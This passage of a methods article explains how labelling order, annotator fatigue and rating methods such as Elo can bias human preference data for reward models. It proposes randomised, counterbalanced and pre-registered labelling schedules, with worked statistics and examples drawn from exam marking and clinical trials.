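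Both responses in a pair have the same position in the labelling order, so a late position can't directly favour either one. But it can bias a comparison of two models through a common opponent. Suppose models A and B are equally good, and attentive annotators prefer each of them to an older model, C, 75% of the time. Annotators judge all of A's comparisons early and all of B's late, when 20% of choices are random. A leads C by 1.10 in log-odds and B leads C by 0.85, so the fitted model predicts that A would beat B 56% of the time.

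A preference for longer responses could have the opposite effect. If late annotators add 0.3 to the score of the longer response, and B's responses are always longer than C's, then B leads C by 1.40. The fitted model then predicts that B would beat A 57% of the time. A gets no length bonus, even if its responses are just as long as B's, because annotators judged them before the preference developed.

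A reward model's input doesn't identify which language model wrote a response, but the reward model can learn to reward whatever style distinguishes one model's answers. This risk is especially high in projects that collect labels in rounds, because new versions of the language model tend to first appear in later rounds.

*Chatbot Arena* describes a case in which timing made a comparison hard to interpret. In late June 2023, OpenAI replaced the March version of GPT-4 with a June version, and the March version left the site. The March version later had a rating of 1201 and the June version 1152, which implies that the March version would win about 57% of the time. Users might have preferred the March version, but the voters or their prompts might also have changed after the switch, and the March version had never faced the newer models. The team brought it back for direct comparisons, and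 it still performed well after about 1,000 new votes.

### Elo ratings and joint fits

The way a project calculates scores can introduce an order effect of its own. The Elo system, developed for chess, updates two ratings after every comparison:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result).

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the update. The expected result for A against B is 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale.

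Order matters in Elo because each update depends on the expected result, which is calculated from the ratings at that moment. Suppose A and B both start at 1400, K is 32, and each wins once. If A wins first, the ratings become 1416 and 1384. B is then slightly less likely to win, so its win adds 17.5 points instead of 16, and B finishes ahead by 1401.5 to 1398.5. If B had won first, A would have finished ahead.

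When Elo ratings are updated after each comparison, the most recent results count most. For two equal models and a K of 32, each new comparison reduces the influence of every earlier one by about 9%, so less than 1% of a result's influence remains after 50 more comparisons. A run of careless labels at the end of a queue could largely determine the final ratings.

In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 comparisons between two models and reshuffled the results to test how their order affected the Elo ratings. The ratings were least stable when the models were nearly equal and K, which scales each rating update, was large. Averaging over at least 100 different orders made the ratings stable.

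A joint Bradley–Terry fit avoids the problem by choosing all the scores at once. Its loss is a sum over the labels, like a reward model's training loss, so the result depends on the number of wins in each pairing and not on their order. Chatbot Arena switched from Elo to a joint fit in December 2023, because most of the models it ranks don't change over time and it has the full history of votes. The site, now called LMArena, still uses a joint fit and reports the results on the Elo scale, according to *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026).

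Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) describe Elo in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* as a form of online gradient descent, which adjusts the scores a little after each result. Developers also train reward models by gradient descent, so a single pass through the labels in the order they were collected could give the latest ones too much influence. Shuffling the training data prevents this.

Shuffling and joint fitting cannot correct a biased label. If a response wins 70 votes out of 100, the fit gives it the same score whether the annotators really disagreed or a fifth of them did not read the responses.

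A joint fit can also go wrong when every label is sound. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated four models whose strengths differed between two tasks. Model B, for example, beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. Early comparisons came mostly from the first task and later ones mostly from the second. Removing D halfway through changed the joint fit's ranking of the models, although their chances of winning on each task stayed the same.

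The fit failed because it gives each model a single score, which can't describe a model that is strong on one task and weak on another. Tang and colleagues also reject the single-score model for real votes from Chatbot Arena (p = 0.001). A reward model is less prone to this problem because it scores each response to a particular prompt, but it still has to learn how the tasks differ. *The Leaderboard Illusion* suggests that the joint fit would probably have remained reliable if every model had appeared throughout.

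## Random order and pre-registered schedules

A labelling project controls its own queue, so it can randomise the order of comparisons and log what each annotator saw, which nobody could do with the parole records. Easy and hard comparisons are then equally likely to come early or late. If the labels still show a trend too steep to be chance, either the annotators changed or some labels are missing. The project can also pre-register the schedule and the analysis by fixing and time-stamping both before anyone sees the labels.

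### A schedule for one round of labelling

In the example schedule below, each annotator works two days, with four sessions a day and 50 comparisons per session. Each day includes one session on each topic (coding, science, advice and creative writing). Comparisons 1 to 25 are the early half of a session, and 26 to 50 are the late half.

| Step | Explanation it tests or rules out |
|---|---|
| Shuffle each session separately for every annotator | Easier comparisons came first |
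| Assign the left and right sides at random | A response won because of its side |
| End each session after 50 comparisons | Annotators postponed long comparisons until after a break |
| Keep skipped and expired comparisons in the record | Annotators avoided certain comparisons late in a session |
| Place hidden repeats at random positions | The later comparisons were different |
| Reissue a fixed set of old comparisons in every round | Newer models changed the responses |

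Shuffling separately for each annotator matters because it places the same comparison early for some annotators and late for others. If a session includes responses from two model versions, the software should shuffle each version's comparisons and split them evenly between the two halves of the session. Otherwise, most of the newer version's comparisons could end up in one half by chance.

Randomizing which side each response appears on also lets researchers measure whether annotators favor one side. If they don't, they should choose the left response about half the time, whatever the mix of comparisons. If the share of left choices rises from 50% early in a session to 56% late in the session, annotators have probably started to rely on the side. None of this needs special software. For example, *Pearmut* (2026), a tool for human evaluation of translations, lets the project manager set the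 item order in advance and by default shuffles the models' outputs within each document.

Fixing the number of comparisons per session removes annotators' main reason to postpone a long one, since it will still be part of the same session. Annotators should be free to pause, but the log should record each pause, and the analysis should use each comparison's scheduled position.

Missing labels can undo the benefit of randomising the order. Suppose annotators skip 2% of comparisons in the early half and 5% in the late half, and the longer response wins 50% of the early labels and 53% of the late ones. Because the missing labels could have gone either way, the early figure with complete data would lie between 49% and 51%, and the late one between about 50.4% and 55.4%. The true change could range from a fall of 0.7 percentage points to a rise of 6.4, so skipping alone could explain the apparent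 drift. Asking annotators to label a random sample of the skipped comparisons would narrow this range.

Replacement labels need a flag too, because they come later than the labels they replace. *LLMAdBench* ran a second round of annotation to replace records that failed its attention checks. That is sensible for a benchmark, but it would complicate a study of drift if tired annotators fail more checks.

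An annotator labelling a hidden repeat has seen the comparison before, so a changed label could be due to familiarity instead of position. The example schedule avoids this by moving repeats in both directions. Each session on the second day repeats six randomly chosen comparisons from the previous day's session on the same topic. Three move from the early half to the late half, and three move from late to early. If tired annotators favour longer responses, those responses should gain votes when a comparison moves later and lose votes when it moves earlier, whereas familiarity should affect both sets in the same way.

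The schedule can't show whether more breaks would help, because everyone rests after 50 comparisons. The project could test this by adding a ten-minute break after comparison 25 in half of the sessions, chosen at random, and comparing the late halves of sessions with and without it. Randomising whole sessions instead of single labels usually requires more data. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a guideline for medical trials that switch whole groups between treatments, notes that randomising groups instead of individuals usually requires more patients. It also recommends that researchers report the number and length of periods, the sequences they used and the potential for carryover. Labelling papers could report the same details.

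### Old comparisons and the example of examination marking

Responses from new model versions can't be shuffled into earlier rounds because they don't exist yet, but a project can show old responses again later. In every round, annotators would label new comparisons together with a fixed set from the first round. If the longer response wins more often among the new comparisons but not in the fixed set, the newer responses probably explain the rise. If it also wins more often in the fixed set, the annotators' judgement, the guidelines or the workforce has changed. Looking only at annotators who took part in both rounds would rule out a change of workforce. Giving part of the set to people who haven't seen it would show whether memory affects the labels.

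Examination boards have long used similar checks. According to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), a guide from England's exams regulator, most boards that mark on screen use "seeding". Before marking starts, senior examiners choose some student answers and agree a mark for each. The boards then mix these seeds at random into the live marking, without the examiner knowing. An examiner whose marks for the seeds are very different from the agreed marks may have to stop and retrain, and the board may check and correct their earlier marking.

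Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira (2016), in *Marking consistency metrics*, describe seeding at four exam boards, where seeds typically made up about 5% of an examiner's work. In 2015, examiners gave the agreed mark to 94.7% of physics seeds, and the other marks were split almost evenly between too harsh and too generous. Rhead and colleagues warn against removing seeds just because examiners often disagree about them, since this would make marking look better than it is. Similarly, removing hidden repeats that annotators often label differently the second time would make labelling look better than it is.

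Preference labelling can't copy seeding exactly, because many comparisons have no correct answer. A project could ask senior staff to set reference labels, but it would then measure whether annotators conform to the staff's taste. Comparing each annotator's labels with their own earlier ones avoids this.

Seeds are also better at catching an inconsistent examiner than at tracking standards from year to year. *Marking consistency metrics an update* reports that consistency in England stayed roughly stable between 2013 and 2017. But new exams need new seeds, and seeds that became easier or harder to mark could hide a change in marking.

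Trend scoring checks for rater drift by having old answers rescored. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, show that the choice of old answers can make raters appear to drift when they haven't. A common method is to pick equal numbers of answers from each score category. The equivalent in preference labelling would be to pick 50 comparisons in which the longer response won and 50 in which it lost.

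To see why this fails, suppose annotators have an 80% chance of choosing the longer response in every comparison, in both rounds. The selected set contains 50 comparisons that the longer response won in the first round and 50 that it lost by chance. In the second round, it wins about 40 of each group. Its share of wins in the selected set therefore rises from 50% to about 80%, although the annotators' preferences have not changed.

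Donoghue and Sgammato tested several methods in a large simulation of examination scores. The usual paired test raised far too many false alarms when the old answers were balanced by score, but it worked properly when the selection matched the original distribution of scores. Another method works with either selection. It takes answers with the same original score and compares second scores from the original occasion with second scores from the later one. On average, this method gave false alarms about 2% of the time or less.

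The simplest solution for a labelling project is to choose the fixed set at random before looking at any labels. The set can still include extra comparisons on a rare topic, such as medicine, because the topic doesn't depend on the annotator's choice. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress mixes balanced and proportional selection, partly to get enough answers with rare scores to diagnose marking problems.

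### Counterbalancing topics and carryover

With few annotators, random order can still be uneven. If 24 people each start with one of four topics at random, six should start with coding on average, but the actual number will often be four or eight. Counterbalancing fixes these numbers in advance. A Williams design uses a small set of orders in which every topic appears equally often in each place and follows every other topic equally often. For the four topics in the example, four orders are enough:

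| Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Science | Writing | Advice |
| Science | Advice | Coding | Writing |
| Advice | Writing | Science | Coding |
| Writing | Coding | Advice | Science |

Each topic appears once in every column, and each of the 12 possible changes of topic happens once. For example, science follows coding in the top row, and coding follows science in the third. The project randomly assigns six of the 24 annotators to each order, then repeats the random assignment for the second day. If a session of coding makes people stricter in the next session, that affects the other three topics equally.

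Williams described these designs in 1949 in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*. A design needs as many orders as treatments if the number of treatments is even, and twice as many if it is odd. Jiang and Chinchilli (2026), in *Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials*, reanalyse a trial of three inhaled drug treatments, which therefore randomised 210 patients among all six possible orders. *The Construction of a Williams Design and Randomization in Cross-Over Clinical Trials*, by Wang, Wang and Gong, provides a program that builds the orders and assigns people to them.

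No topic follows itself within a day, so the design can't show the effect of two coding sessions in a row. Jiang and Chinchilli explain that repeating the last treatment in each order solves this problem. In the labelling example, this would add a fifth session to the day.

Within a session, a plain shuffle is usually enough. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, compared shuffling with Williams designs for language models that rate a batch of items in sequence. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of research proposals that came right after a rejection, but 66.6% of those that came after an acceptance. Li and Ding then simulated judges based on such models, each choosing the best of six items. A judge whose ratings depended strongly on position picked the best item 1 to 3 percentage points more often with a Williams design than with shuffling. For another judge,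 the choice of design made no detectable difference. They expect the benefit to shrink with more items, because most of the unevenness was in the first position. A session of 50 comparisons would therefore gain little from a Williams design.

### What to fix before labelling starts

Even with a good schedule, an analyst who can choose the analysis afterwards may find drift that isn't there. There are at least six possible outcomes, such as ties, wins for the longer response and time per label. Combining six outcomes with three definitions of "late" and three rules for excluding annotators gives 54 possible analyses. If these were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 94%. Real analyses overlap, so the chance would be lower, but still far above 5%.

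Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, uses a simulation of anchoring, the tendency to be swayed by an irrelevant number, to demonstrate the problem. Across 2,430 versions of the experiment, which differed in choices such as the model, the prompt and the treatment of outliers, the results ranged from strong anchoring to the reverse. Vaccaro argues that the risk is greatest when researchers have many choices and can try each one with little effort. Both conditions also hold when researchers analyse an existing labelling log.

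A plan for the example schedule could be short:

| What to fix | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Random seed | One number, from which the software generates every order |
| Assignment rule | Williams design for topics, separate shuffles within sessions, random sides |
| Stopping rule | 36 annotators, with none added after anyone has seen the results |
| Main drift measure | Share of wins for the longer response in late halves minus early halves, without repeats |
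| Exclusions | Annotators who fail checks in their opening session, with results reported both with and without them |
| Statistical model | Separate effects for comparisons, annotators and sessions |
| Test and decision | Two-sided permutation test at 5%; consider shorter sessions if the estimated drift is at least 3 points |

The exclusion rule uses only the opening session because removing people for careless work late in the day could remove the fatigue that the project is meant to detect. Researchers using Vaccaro's template also describe any pilot tests, since a plan may look successful only because they had already tried several others.

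The seed belongs in the plan because a manager could otherwise generate many orders and pick a convenient one. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026), a study of how language models interpret therapy cases, generated a Williams design for ten therapeutic frameworks from a recorded seed. It also published hashes (short codes that change if anyone alters a file) of its prompt template and set of cases. *TypedCSIP* (2026), a study of AI classification of conflicts between laws, tied its seeds to the hash of its registered plan, so there was no seed to choose.

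The plan also needs a check that labelling followed the schedule. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) describes a pre-registered test of whether background information improves a transcription tool, including an audit to confirm that the intended change had taken place. In a labelling project, a similar audit would compare the log with the planned order, in case a manager had moved urgent tasks forward.

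The statistical model can estimate drift and carryover together:

log-odds that the longer response wins = comparison + annotator + session + β · late + γ · previous.

The comparison effect accounts for some longer responses being better than others, the annotator effect for some people liking length more, and the session effect for good and bad days. "Late" is 1 in the late half and 0 in the early half, so β measures drift. "Previous" is 1 if the preceding comparison had some feature chosen in advance, such as two very long responses, so γ measures carryover. The project should also let β differ between annotators, because a few people may tire while most don't.

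Li and Ding use a similar model for AI judges, but it includes the previous rating instead of a feature of the previous item. The feature is safer to use with human annotators because the schedule assigned it at random, whereas the previous rating also depends on the annotator's mood, which may last into the next comparison.

### A permutation test that follows the schedule

A permutation test shows how much drift to expect by chance if order had no effect on any label. The analyst keeps each annotator's label attached to its comparison and generates 10,000 new schedules with the same rules as the original. Each new schedule moves some labels between the early and late halves, and the analyst recalculates the drift measure for each one. If 2% of these schedules produce a drift at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, the p-value is about 0.02.

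The new schedules must follow every restriction that applied to the real one. For example, if annotators did 100 arithmetic comparisons and then 100 poetry comparisons, with random order within each set, the test may shuffle only within each set. Shuffling all 200 together would create schedules that could never have happened, and the difference between arithmetic and poetry would look like drift. A permutation test on data from *LLMAdBench* would likewise have to exclude orders that show the same advertised product or company twice in a row.

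A small design may allow too few orders for a randomisation test to give strong evidence. *The analysis of continuous data from n-of-1 trials using paired cycles*, a tutorial on trials in a single patient, describes dividing the trial into pairs of periods and randomising which of two treatments comes first in each. Three pairs allow only 2³ = 8 sequences, so even the most extreme result would have a one-sided p-value of 1/8, which is weak evidence. A shuffled session of 50 comparisons avoids this problem because it has far more possible orders.

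The test doesn't require labels to be independent, because it doesn't treat them as random draws. But a low p-value shows only that order affected some labels. The cause could be fatigue, carryover, or swings in mood that happened to fall mostly in the late halves. The model and the hidden repeats help distinguish these causes.

### How many labels a test needs

Small shifts require a lot of data. To compare a proportion p₁ in the early half with p₂ in the late half, the approximate number of independent labels in each half is

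n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. A project needs about 4,350 labels per half, or 8,700 in total, to detect a shift from 50% to 53%, but only about 385 per half to detect a shift from 50% to 60%.

In the example schedule, each annotator provides 188 labels per half, excluding repeats, so reaching 4,350 labels per half takes 24 annotators. With only one annotator's labels, a project could reliably detect only a shift of about 14 points or more, so it shouldn't judge individuals on a trend line from two days' work.

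Labels from the same person and session are rarely independent. Stable differences between annotators cancel out here because everyone contributes equally to both halves, but temporary swings in a person's labelling don't. If labels within the same half of a session have an extra correlation of 0.02, the design effect for 25 labels is 1 + 24 × 0.02 = 1.48. The project then needs about 6,440 labels per half, which requires 36 annotators if the four topic orders are to stay equally common.

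Those 36 people would also provide 864 hidden repeats. In the small study where people judged comparisons again after three days, 32% of labels changed. At that rate, 864 repeats could detect a shift of about 5 percentage points, so they would be a useful check but could not replace the main test. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that testing every label for consistency would be expensive, but argue that even a small set of repeats can be informative, though they don't specify how small.

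### Objections to random order

Random order spreads carryover evenly but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example, a run of padded answers cut a detailed response's chance of winning from 62% to 45%. If a fifth of comparisons come after such a run, the detailed response wins 58.6% of the time overall. Every comparison is equally likely to follow such a run, but the reward model still learns to score detail too low. Preventing this would require fewer padded answers, or a break or a neutral item after them.

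Simple averages can still mislead when the order is shuffled. Li and Ding simulated two groups of items with the same average quality, where one group varied much more than the other. Average ratings made the more varied group look better in 83.1% of simulations with 30 shuffled batches and 98.1% with 150, so collecting more data made this error more likely.

The cause is that win probability doesn't rise linearly with score. Suppose two responses face the same opponent. If one ties it on the Bradley–Terry scale and the other leads by 2, they win 50% and 88% of the time, an average of 69%. If both lead by 1, they each win 73% of the time, although the average lead is the same. Fitting scores, as reward models do, avoids the problem. Comparing the early and late halves is also a safe test for drift, because random order gives both halves the same expected mix. But the same change in scores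 moves a close preference by more percentage points than a lopsided one, so the size of the drift can't be compared directly across topics.

Annotators may also concentrate better when similar comparisons are grouped together. Switching between poems and code could be tiring, and the crowd workers in Knaeble and colleagues' study found sorted items more varied than randomly ordered ones. The example schedule therefore gives each session a single topic and randomises only the order of the topics and the order of comparisons within each session.

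The most serious objection to a fully random queue is its cost, since choosing informative pairs can train a reward model with fewer labels. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) goes further and matches items to annotators according to each annotator's past accuracy, mood and fatigue. This reduced labelling errors in simulations, but the study assumed that fatigue makes annotators less accurate, so the result doesn't show how much real projects would gain. If such a system gave tired people the easy items, it could also hide fatigue from anyone looking at average accuracy.

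A project can keep most of the saving by randomising part of the queue. It could reserve a fifth of all positions, chosen in advance, for comparisons drawn at random from a fixed pool, and let the software choose the rest. Only the random fifth would count towards the drift measure. Getting 8,700 random labels would take 43,500 labels in total, about 3% of the comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2-Chat. The surrounding comparisons would still change as the software learned, so drift in the random labels could be an order effect caused by carryover rather than fatigue.

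The software could also select each comparison with a known probability and record that probability, so that inverse probability weighting can restore the original mix of comparisons. A comparison with a 5% chance of selection would get a weight of 20. Weights that large make the estimate noisy, so the software should give every comparison a reasonable minimum chance of selection.

### Is pre-registration worth the cost?

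Pre-registration is still rare in language technology research, as *TypedCSIP* notes, and companies that run commercial labelling projects have further reasons to avoid it. They change their guidelines and models from week to week, and they don't want competitors to read their plans. The direct cost is modest, though. On the $500,000 contract that Lambert describes, using 5% of the labels for repeats would cost about $25,000 if the whole price went to labels. Writing the plan might take a few days.

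A pre-registered plan can remain valid when the project changes if the team records each change with its date and reason, before anyone looks at the drift results, and reports the original analysis alongside any new one. A company that wants to keep its plan secret at first can publish a cryptographic hash of it at the start and release the plan later, so that outsiders can confirm the file hasn't changed. The company should also state how many plans it registered, because otherwise it could reveal only the one that worked.

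A registered plan is of little use if nobody compares it with the results. *RegCheck* (2026), which presents a tool for such comparisons, argues that overworked peer reviewers are unlikely to make them by hand. In a commercial project, the buyer could assign the task to someone outside the team that manages the annotators. Publishing the schedule would help outsiders, who often have little information about how labelling was done. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to examine reports of 2,667 annotation tasks. Papers frequently stated how many items people labelled, but often omitted how the annotators were trained and how well they agreed.

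A manager who notices a dip in agreement during routine monitoring can investigate it right away, without registering a plan publicly. A short, time-stamped internal plan is worth writing before a company discards thousands of labels or changes people's shifts because of apparent fatigue, since a wrong diagnosis could easily cost more than the test. A company that publishes a claim about its annotators' fatigue should register the plan publicly, as the Swedish nurse study did.
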